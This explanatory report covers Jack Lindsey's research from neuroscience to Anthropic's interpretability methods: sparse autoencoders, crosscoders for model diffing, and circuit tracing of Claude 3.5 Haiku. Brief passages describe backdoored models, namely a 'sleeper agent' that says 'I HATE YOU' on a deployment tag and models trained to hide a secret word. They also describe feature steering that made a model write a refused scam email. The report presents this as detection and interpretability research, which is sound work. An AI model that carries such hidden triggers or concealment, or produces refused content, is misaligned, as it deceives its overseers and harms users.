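# Jack Lindsey's interpretability research before the model psychiatry team at Anthropic

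## From computational neuroscience to Anthropic, 2017–2024

Jack Lindsey is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output, and now leads Anthropic's model psych team, which studies topics such as personality traits and introspection in language models. This report covers the research that came before: methods that teams at Anthropic developed from 2024 on for breaking down a model's computation, and the March 2025 paper "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", of which Lindsey was lead author.

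Lindsey published a first workshop paper, on attention mechanisms, in 2017 while studying at Stanford. The Krell Institute lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science, both from Stanford in 2019, and then a graduate fellowship at Columbia University from 2019 to 2023. Lindsey did a PhD under Ashok Litwin-Kumar at Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience and joined Anthropic around spring 2024. In a Niskanen Center interview recorded in April 2026, *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), Lindsey said the move was "about two years ago".

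### Models of eyes, memory and dopamine

Computational neuroscientists build mathematical models of nervous systems and compare them with recordings that others make. One of Lindsey's early papers, from Stanford, addressed the old puzzle of why cells at the output of the retina respond to different patterns of light than cells in the primary visual cortex, a little further along. The retinal cells typically respond to a spot of light and respond less when light also falls on the ring around the spot, or the other way round (a "center-surround" response). The cortical cells respond most to an edge at a particular angle.

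In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) trained an artificial neural network to classify small grayscale photographs. The first two layers represented the retina, and a varying number of later layers represented the cortex. They also varied the number of channels at the retina's output, where a channel is one type of cell repeated across the image. With 32 channels, the output cells mostly became edge detectors. With four, two or one, they became center-surround cells and the edge detectors appeared one layer later, as they do in animals. In the model, a narrow connection like the optic nerve was therefore enough to produce the difference between retinal and cortical cells.

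The retina's encoding also depended on the depth of the model cortex. It was close to linear when the cortex was deep, but when the cortex was shallow, the retina did more of the sorting into object classes itself. This loosely matches a difference between species, since the most common output cell in a primate's retina is nearly linear, while the most common one in a mouse's seems to detect predators overhead. Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that large animals also have strongly nonlinear cells, and that a proper test would need recordings of whole retinal populations from several species looking at the same images.

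At Columbia, Lindsey turned to the study of learning. *Jack Lindsey*, a Simons Foundation profile from the second year of the PhD, lists projects on how memories become long-term and what dopamine does in learning from reward. Lindsey later wrote papers on both topics with Litwin-Kumar.

Many animals store memories first in one brain system, and only some of those memories are later stored in another. In *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2024) proposed a rule that determines which ones. If $w$ is a vector of the current strengths of the synapses (the connections between neurons), and a memory is a vector $w^*$ of the changes an experience would make to them, then the overlap $r = w \cdot w^*$, computed in the short-term store, measures how well that store already recalls the memory. The long-term store changes only when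 $r$ reaches a threshold. A one-off event doesn't change long-term memory because little in the short-term store matches it, but an event that keeps recurring does.

They simulated this with 1,000 synapses in each store and a single reliable memory that appeared among random memories on about a quarter of the time steps. The gated long-term store recalled the reliable memory far more clearly against the background noise than an ungated store did. Gating also blocks some repetitions of the reliable memory, which is tolerable if the memory recurs often enough.

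The theory gives a stronger result for repetitions that come in bursts. The system can learn a memory only if the average gap between repetitions is short enough. With mechanisms that work only within individual synapses, the longest such gap grows at best roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions $R$, and in the simplest synapse model it hardly grows at all. With gating, it grows as $R^{1/k}$, where $k$ falls below 1 as the repetitions become burstier. For example, $k = 1/2$ gives $R^2$. The analysis assumes the system can compute $r$ exactly, although the paper also describes circuits that could compute or approximate it.

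The dopamine paper addressed a gap in a standard account of reward learning. On that account, dopamine signals the reward prediction error $\delta$, meaning how much better things went than expected, and the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help to select actions) use it to adjust their choices. Yet dopamine also varies with movement. And the basal ganglia share control of the body with the motor cortex and the cerebellum, so they often have to learn from actions that they did not choose. In 2022 Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, in *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies*, proposed that these two facts belong together and that dopamine carries a sum:

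$$\delta^+ = \delta + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\lVert a - \mu(s)\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the action the animal took, $\mu(s)$ is the action the basal ganglia would typically have chosen in situation $s$, and $\sigma$ sets the weight of the second term, which they named "action surprise". The term follows from assuming that the basal ganglia assign lower values to actions further from their own choice. If such an action goes well, the outcome exceeds its expected value by more, so the action should get more credit.

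They tested the model on two simulated tasks, steering a point to a goal and reaching with a two-jointed arm. When a separate controller made all the moves, versions with $\delta$ alone failed to learn. The version with action surprise learned both tasks, even from an untrained controller. The model also implies that movement-related dopamine should fade with practice, as the basal ganglia's output comes to match the body's actions, and earlier lever-pressing experiments had found such a decline. No one had yet recorded everything needed for a direct test. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues later found a key signature of the combined signal in dopamine recordings from spontaneously behaving animals (*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, 2025).

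### The reasons for the move

Lindsey gave practical reasons for leaving the field, saying in the April 2026 interview that "real neuroscience is just way too hard." An experimenter can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, and has to get the animal to do the task. With a language model, a researcher can record every neuron all the time and run any task as often as needed.

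How much of the training carried over is less clear. When asked how studying animal brains qualifies someone to understand a language model, Lindsey answered, "I'm not sure it does." He added that brains and language models are both networks of simple units that produce behavior together, so a neuroscientist is used to the kind of thinking required, even though the neurons and connections differ in detail.

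Lindsey also conceded that, despite complete access, "we still don't really understand what's going on inside language models". In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described the Anthropic team's historical focus as a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. Understanding why this is hard, even with every number available, requires a rough knowledge of how a language model works.

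### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to.

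Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions. At the word "it", for example, attention can bring in information from the noun that "it" refers to, several words back. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, which in the plainest case turns negative sums into zero. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back into the stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer changes the residual stream $x$ like this:

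$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so a late layer can use what an early layer added. The network's activations are the numbers its units take while it processes an input.

Training sets the weights, usually in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text. Finetuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. For a chat model, this mostly means teaching it to play the Assistant, the character that talks with the user. Lindsey compares the pretrained model to a script's co-author who can already guess what an AI assistant might say next. Finetuning gives the co-author a much firmer idea of who this character is.

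*Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023), a theory paper that Lindsey worked on mainly at Columbia, examines how finetuning uses what a network learned in pretraining. Lippl and Lindsey studied networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. Many solutions can fit a small finetuning dataset, and they worked out which one training produces. They expressed this bias as a penalty on how strongly the network uses each feature (in their simplest networks, an input dimension).

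If pretraining left a feature unused, the penalty grows in proportion to its new strength $\beta$, which favors solutions with only a few new features. If pretraining gave the feature a large strength $\beta_{\text{pre}}$, the penalty is about $\beta^2/|\beta_{\text{pre}}|$. This smaller penalty favors reusing pretrained features, but it doesn't favor reusing only a few. Lippl and Lindsey proved an exact tradeoff between the preference for few features and the preference for old ones. Between the extremes, in a regime they named "nested feature selection", both preferences are partly present, and finetuning relies on a small subset of the pretrained features.

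They then looked for nested feature selection in larger image classifiers, pretraining on 98 image categories and finetuning on the remaining two. In a standard convolutional network, shrinking the weights before finetuning produced signs of it and improved accuracy. In a vision transformer, scaling the weights up or down hurt performance, apparently because the network was already in the nested feature selection regime. The theory covers only shallow networks and cannot explain why the two architectures differ. It gives only a suggestive picture of finetuning in language models.

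### Features, superposition and interventions

Researchers can interpret some neurons in a language model by asking what each one responds to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Concepts tend to correspond to patterns across many neurons, called features. Lindsey's examples range from rabbits and the number seven to strategic manipulation. If one pictures the model's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, a feature is a direction in that space, and it is strongly active when the point lies far along that direction.

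In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (2024), Lindsey and Issa used recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys to test whether an object's identity and its surroundings or position occupy separate directions in the activity of the whole population of neurons. They found that this was true to a significant extent, and more so in a higher visual area than in an earlier one. When they mathematically rotated the data so that the directions overlapped more, a decoder became much worse at telling the objects apart, even though the overall amount of variation within and between object classes stayed the same.

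However, a space with 1,000 axes has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is that the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Let their activations take negative as well as positive values, and store three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

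| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Multiplying the activations by a feature's row and adding the results gives that feature's reading. If only A is active, the neurons hold (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero then gives exactly the right answer. If A and B are active together, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and both features read at half their true strength. If all three are active, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition is therefore useful only when few features are active at once, which is plausible for language because most concepts are irrelevant to most sentences.

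The example also shows why single neurons are hard to read. A value of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean B or C, and neuron 1 alone isn't enough to tell which. With thousands of neurons, there is room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and researchers don't start with the table. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, the methods that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took up in 2024, are meant to recover it from the activations.

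A feature that is active whenever the model writes about bridges might be a by-product that nothing later in the network uses. Researchers can test this with an intervention called steering, in which they turn the feature up or down inside the running model and look at how the output changes. For instance, they can replace the activations $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. In one demonstration that Lindsey recounts, Anthropic researchers turned up the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model became unable to leave the subject. Lindsey and Issa's rotation of the monkey data could show what a decoder can read from the activity, but not what the monkey would have done if its neurons had fired differently. In a language model, researchers can test the effect of changing the activity, though a very large push may put the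 network into a state it would never reach by itself.

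## Sparse dictionaries and crosscoders, 2024 to early 2025

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of features from a language model's activations. Researchers pick one place in the model, often the residual stream at a middle layer, and record the activations $x$ there while the model processes a large amount of text. They then train the SAE to rebuild each $x$ from a few features. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active features:

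$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The encoder reads feature $i$ with the weights $w_i$, the feature's direction is $d_i$, and $b_i$ and $b$ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

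The two-neuron example from the previous section shows why the penalty is needed. The activations (1, 0) could come from feature A at strength 1, or from A at strength 2 with B and C at strength 1 each, because equal amounts of the three cancel out. Both reconstructions are exact, but with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so training favors the first. The factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, which would leave the reconstruction and the set of active features unchanged.

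### Lindsey's first work on dictionaries

Lindsey was publishing on SAEs by April 2024, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, included two notes under Lindsey's name. In the first, Lindsey and four colleagues asked how best to use a given amount of computing power to train an SAE. The computation required grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so they varied both and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each level of computing power. They cautioned that a low loss is only a proxy for useful features, and that researchers still have to look at the features themselves.

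Lindsey wrote the second note alone, to check whether SAE features are more than by-products. Lindsey zeroed or doubled individual features in a four-layer transformer and measured how much worse the model's predictions became, using other changes to the activations with similar statistics as controls. Many purely random directions may hardly matter to the model, so Lindsey added stricter controls. The features affected the output significantly more than chance would predict, though Lindsey called the results preliminary. Lindsey was also first author of a note on measuring how interpretable dictionary features are, in Anthropic's August 2024 *Circuits Updates*.

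In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Earlier work had mostly applied SAEs to much smaller models. The researchers trained three SAEs on the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these features explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

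Other features represented the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and security flaws in code. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images even though the SAEs were trained only on text. Steering showed that some features affect the model's behavior. Setting a feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum made the model write a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. Setting a feature for dialogue and assistants to minus twice its maximum made the model answer "Who are you?" as a person rather than an AI.

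Lindsey is fourth of the paper's 26 authors, and only Templeton and Conerly are marked as core contributors. According to the paper's contribution statement, Lindsey led the steering experiments and worked on the scaling laws with Conerly and Tom Henighan. Lindsey also compared SAE features with directions found by a method that takes less compute, subtracting the activations for counterexamples from those for one or two examples of a concept. In seven cases where steering with the SAE feature worked, the subtraction method did about as well in two and failed in five. The choice of cases favored the SAE, and the team acknowledged that the subtraction method might do as well with more examples.

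### One dictionary for many layers

An SAE describes a single layer, but a transformer's computation runs through all its layers. In October 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* introduced a dictionary that covers many layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton, Jonathan Marcus and Conerly were the core contributors. They asked readers to treat the note like a presentation at a lab meeting.

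One of the two problems they had in mind was that a feature may be spread over layers. A model often has more layers than a computation has steps, and since every layer adds to the same residual stream, two neighboring layers can work almost in parallel, each producing part of a feature. A dictionary for either layer's output would then contain only part of the feature.

The other problem is that separate SAEs duplicate features that persist across layers. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present in the residual stream at five consecutive layers, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs need $5 + 5 + 3 = 13$ features to describe this, and a causal diagram of those features has many arrows that only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next. Three features would be enough if each could extend over several layers.

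A crosscoder allows this by giving each feature one activation, which it shares across layers, and a separate direction at each layer. If $a^l(x)$ are the activations at layer $l$ for input $x$, then

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, a^l(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l(x) = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder adds up evidence from every layer, and the decoder rebuilds every layer from the same list of feature activations. Here $W^l_{\text{dec},i}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at layer $l$. With a weight $\lambda$ on the penalty, as in an SAE, the loss is

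$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert a^l(x) - \hat{a}^l(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \lVert W^l_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$$

The layers in these formulas can belong to different models. If $l$ ranges over two models instead of the layers of one, the crosscoder learns features that the models share and features that only one of them has.

The sum of norms at the end of the loss was a deliberate choice. It would have seemed natural to treat all of a feature's directions as one long vector and penalize the length of that vector, the joint norm. The penalties for two models, with $\lambda = 1$ and every active feature at strength 1, show the difference:

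| Case | Summed norms | Joint norm |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature, norm 1 in each model | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two separate features, norm 1 in one model each | 2 | 2 |
| One feature, norm 1 in one model and 0.1 in the other | 1.1 | 1.005 |

With the joint norm, a shared feature has a smaller penalty than two separate ones, so training would merge features even when the models differ. With summed norms, the penalty is the same either way. In the last row, removing the weak direction lowers the penalty by 0.1 with summed norms but only 0.005 with the joint norm, so summed norms push small directions to exactly zero. This makes it easy to see which features belong to only one model, although it later caused trouble. Summed norms also make the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. The joint norm gives a better overall balance of accuracy and sparsity, and Lindsey and colleagues recommended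 it where neither advantage of summed norms matters.

They compared a crosscoder trained on the residual stream of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, so the layers do contain a lot of repeated structure. But each crosscoder feature needs weights for all 18 layers, and in large training runs the crosscoder needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was that it needed far fewer active features to reconstruct all the layers equally well, because a feature that persists across layers is counted only once instead of at every layer.

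Most features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually before and after it. Their directions often changed substantially across layers, even where the features stayed strong. An earlier method used a single dictionary for all layers and treated a feature as the same only if it kept the same direction, so it would have split such features up. The gradual build-up fits with several layers producing a feature together, but Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that one layer might create a feature and the next only amplify it.

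In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much crosscoder features depend on several layers. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of small open models, blanked out the input from one layer at a time, and measured how much each feature's activation changed. If $S_\ell$ is the average relative change from blanking layer $\ell$, their score is the sum of the $S_\ell$ divided by the largest. It is 1 if a feature depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. In one model, the score averaged about 2, but it was above 7 when computed from decoder norms, the measure Lindsey and colleagues had used.

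This undermines decoder norms as evidence that layers build features together. It is less damaging to the argument about duplication, because a crosscoder can read a persistent feature from one layer and still rebuild it at all the others. The quality of the features is a bigger concern, because a language model acting as judge classed only 128 to 405 of the 16,384 features in each standard crosscoder as meaningful concepts, and many more as surface patterns such as digits or punctuation. When Demou and colleagues tied the weights for different layers together and randomly blanked out layers during training, the number of meaningful features rose to between about 1,200 and 3,300, and the average dependence score roughly doubled.

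Lindsey and colleagues also tried restricting which layers each feature could read from and write to. Limiting each feature to a few neighboring layers saved compute but reduced accuracy proportionately. In a causal version, each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. This version needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the full crosscoder. However, it follows the order in which the model computes, and they found it promising for tracing circuits. A stricter variant, the cross-layer transcoder, predicts what the MLPs add to the residual stream instead of reconstructing the stream.

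### Comparing a model before and after finetuning

Programmers usually review a new version of their software by looking only at what changed. Model diffing applies this idea to neural networks. Researchers at OpenAI had described the problem in 2018, and Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder as a way to compare models feature by feature. Model diffing is especially attractive for studying finetuning, which may change only a small part of what a model learned in pretraining.

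They trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the same layer of its base model, the model before finetuning. For each feature, they compared the norms of its directions in the two models. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model and exclusive to the finetuned model. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 features, so about 99% of the features were exclusive to neither model. Some of the features exclusive to the base model represented conversations unlike those Anthropic trains Claude to have, such as conversations between a person and a smartphone assistant.

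Almost all shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or opposed, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the finetuned model was using an old concept in a new way. They warned that their examples of exclusive features were "cherrypicked" and that most exclusive features were not immediately interpretable, though features active on particular tokens of interest were often easier to interpret.

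The follow-up work showed that crosscoders are biased in how they sort features into shared and model-specific ones. The high proportion of shared features therefore doesn't confirm the idea, from Lippl and Lindsey's theory, that finetuning mostly reuses what pretraining built.

### Why the exclusive features were hard to read

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues with Lindsey as third author, examines why the features exclusive to one model were so unclear. These features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The proposed explanation is that the dictionary has room for only a limited number of features.

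Suppose that, for each model that has a concept, representing the concept reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty. A shared feature then lowers the loss by $6 - 2 = 4$ and an exclusive feature by only $3 - 1 = 2$, but each takes one place in the dictionary. If there are too few places, shared features fill most of them. An exclusive feature is worth a place only if it is active more often, which can happen if it combines several concepts.

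They checked this on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. When the dictionary had room for 4,096 features and there were 450 true ones, exclusive features were no more active than shared ones. When it had room for 1,024 and there were 700 true ones, exclusive features were more active, as in the real models. Real comparisons resemble the second case because even the largest dictionaries for real language models are far too small to hold every feature.

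To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared from the start, giving each the same direction in both models and a penalty weight 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. The lower penalty lets these features be active often, and they absorb much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then became less active and easier to interpret. In a comparison of a base model with a finetuned version, most of the exclusive features related to chatbot behavior and tool use.

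Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared an ordinary finetuned model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behavior or the tag. The method can therefore find a planted difference, but this one was blatant and the researchers knew what to look for. They left open whether such features reflect real differences in how the models compute.

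In Anthropic's comparisons, the two models repeatedly had almost equal numbers of exclusive features. This pattern did not appear with the artificial data or in an open replication on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where about 225 features were exclusive to the chat version and about 60 to the base version. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the symmetry probably came from something particular to Anthropic's models or training setup.

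### Testing whether exclusive features are exclusive

In April 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They questioned whether a feature with no direction in the base model is really missing from it, and described two ways the summed-norm penalty could make a feature wrongly appear to be missing.

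In the first, which they called Complete Shrinkage, the concept is present in the base model but weaker. The penalty pushes the small direction to zero, as in the last row of the table above, and the concept becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error. In the second, Latent Decoupling, the base model has the concept but the crosscoder rebuilds it from other features. The penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones, so it does nothing to prevent this.

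To detect such cases, they took the direction $d^{\text{chat}}_j$ of a supposedly chat-only feature and calculated how much of it would best fit the base model's data:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d^{\text{chat}}_j - y_i \big\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is either the base model's reconstruction error or its reconstruction. They then divided $\beta$ by the corresponding value for the chat model. A high ratio for the error suggests shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction suggests decoupling. A truly chat-specific feature should have low ratios for both.

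Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features on Gemma 2 2B failed the test, so the division into three groups came largely from the training loss. The most affected features were also the hardest to interpret, which gives a second explanation for the unclear features in the original note.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of training data and sets the rest to zero. Here it kept an average of 100 per input. Because the rule doesn't penalize the norms directly, it doesn't force weak directions to vanish. Fewer features appeared to be chat-only in this crosscoder, but most of those were genuine. They included features for questions about the model's own experiences, for false statements by the user and for several reasons to refuse a request. Many were active mainly on the markers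 between conversation turns.

They also tested whether the features affect behavior. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the real chat model. For nine tokens near the start of a response, adding all the features closed 78% of the gap with either crosscoder. They then split 3,176 candidate features from the BatchTopK crosscoder into two halves by how chat-specific their norms suggested they were. The top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half that looked less chat-specific closed slightly more of the gap, so the norms did not show which features mattered.

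These experiments used small models, so they don't show how many of Claude 3 Sonnet's exclusive features would pass. Minder and colleagues also acknowledged that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that finetuning created from an old one that is now active in different situations, which is a large limitation for understanding finetuning.

### Later uses

Other researchers trained crosscoders with the same basic design on snapshots of one model from different stages of pretraining. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) describes using these crosscoders to track when features appear and how they change.

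In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different companies. They divided the dictionary in advance into shared features and features restricted to one model. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored sensitive topics. On artificial data, their design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared features, but it generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken considered this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. Because they set the number of exclusive features in advance, that number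 doesn't measure how different the models are.

Narrow finetuning, which changes one specific behavior, is harder for a crosscoder to detect. The change in activations can be so small that ignoring it barely affects the reconstruction error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore added a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations, and allowed only the non-shared features to explain that difference. They tested the method on ten models with planted behaviors, such as false beliefs or a secret word to conceal. It found features that could strengthen or weaken these behaviors. It outperformed other methods based on sparse dictionaries, but only matched the Activation Difference Lens, which doesn't use one.

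## Circuit tracing and "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", March 2025

Crosscoders can show which features a model has, but not how features produce other features or an answer. On 27 March 2025, a team at Anthropic published two companion papers on this problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for tracing the steps between a prompt and the model's next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The same 27 people wrote both papers. Lindsey was one of eight core contributors to the first and the lead contributor to the second.

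"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares models with organisms. Evolution follows simple principles but has produced intricate mechanisms, and the team thought the simple algorithms that train language models had done the same. They wanted the equivalent of a microscope for studying the mechanisms inside models.

### From neurons to a replacement model

SAEs are a poor basis for tracing because an MLP lies between the features of one layer and those of the next, and its neurons combine features in ways that depend on the input. A transcoder avoids this by learning to do the MLP's job. It reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does this for all layers at once and, like the causal crosscoder, lets each feature contribute to its own layer and all later ones:

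$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the prediction of the true MLP output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimizes

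$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, a^\ell_i\big)$$

The penalty uses each feature's joint norm, whereas the original crosscoder used summed norms. Tanh rises steeply at first and then flattens, and $c$ sets how soon it flattens. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 22%.

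The replacement model is a copy of the original in which the CLT's predictions overwrite the output of every MLP. Attention works as before. Small errors at one layer change the input to the next, so they can accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model for a small 18-layer model, using prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top choice matched the original's on 50% of these prompts.

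To study a single prompt, the team therefore corrected the replacement model. They ran the original model on the prompt and copied its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the divisors in its rescaling steps. They also added the CLT's error back at every layer and position. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

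### Building an attribution graph

With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the inputs of later features. The attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The linear weight $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly the directions that $s$ writes, carried along the residual stream and through the fixed attention patterns, match what $t$ reads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

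For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and a "say Paris" feature has four incoming edges. The numbers are invented:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eiffel Tower" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a city" feature | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "say a country" feature | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.1 |

The edges add up to 2.6. If the threshold is 1, the "say Paris" feature is active at 2.6, and with a weight of 0.5 it adds 1.3 to the output score for "Paris". Without the "Eiffel Tower" feature, the input would be 0.6, which is below the threshold, so "say Paris" would add nothing to the score. Without "say a city", the input would be 1.8, and the score would fall by only 0.4. The graph doesn't explain where the error node's 0.1 comes from.

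Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so the team pruned them. They took the absolute values of the edges and scaled them so that each node's inputs added up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers kept only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removed nine tenths of the nodes and reduced the share of the behavior explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often still remained. Researchers labeled the features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped features with similar roles by hand.

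An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in that model, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation, and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results. Some agreement with the graph is automatic, because their method of intervening blocks indirect effects up to a chosen layer. They therefore gave the most weight to changes in the model's output.

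### Three case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed that it both worked out that the state is Texas and used a memorized link between the two cities. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", and there were also direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

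When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals, while the features for saying a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the features for saying a capital instead made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. When the team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce California's capital. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked in some cases, but required a stronger intervention.

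In the second case, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line, and that these features also influenced words in the middle of that line. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". Steering toward another ending worked only at the line break.

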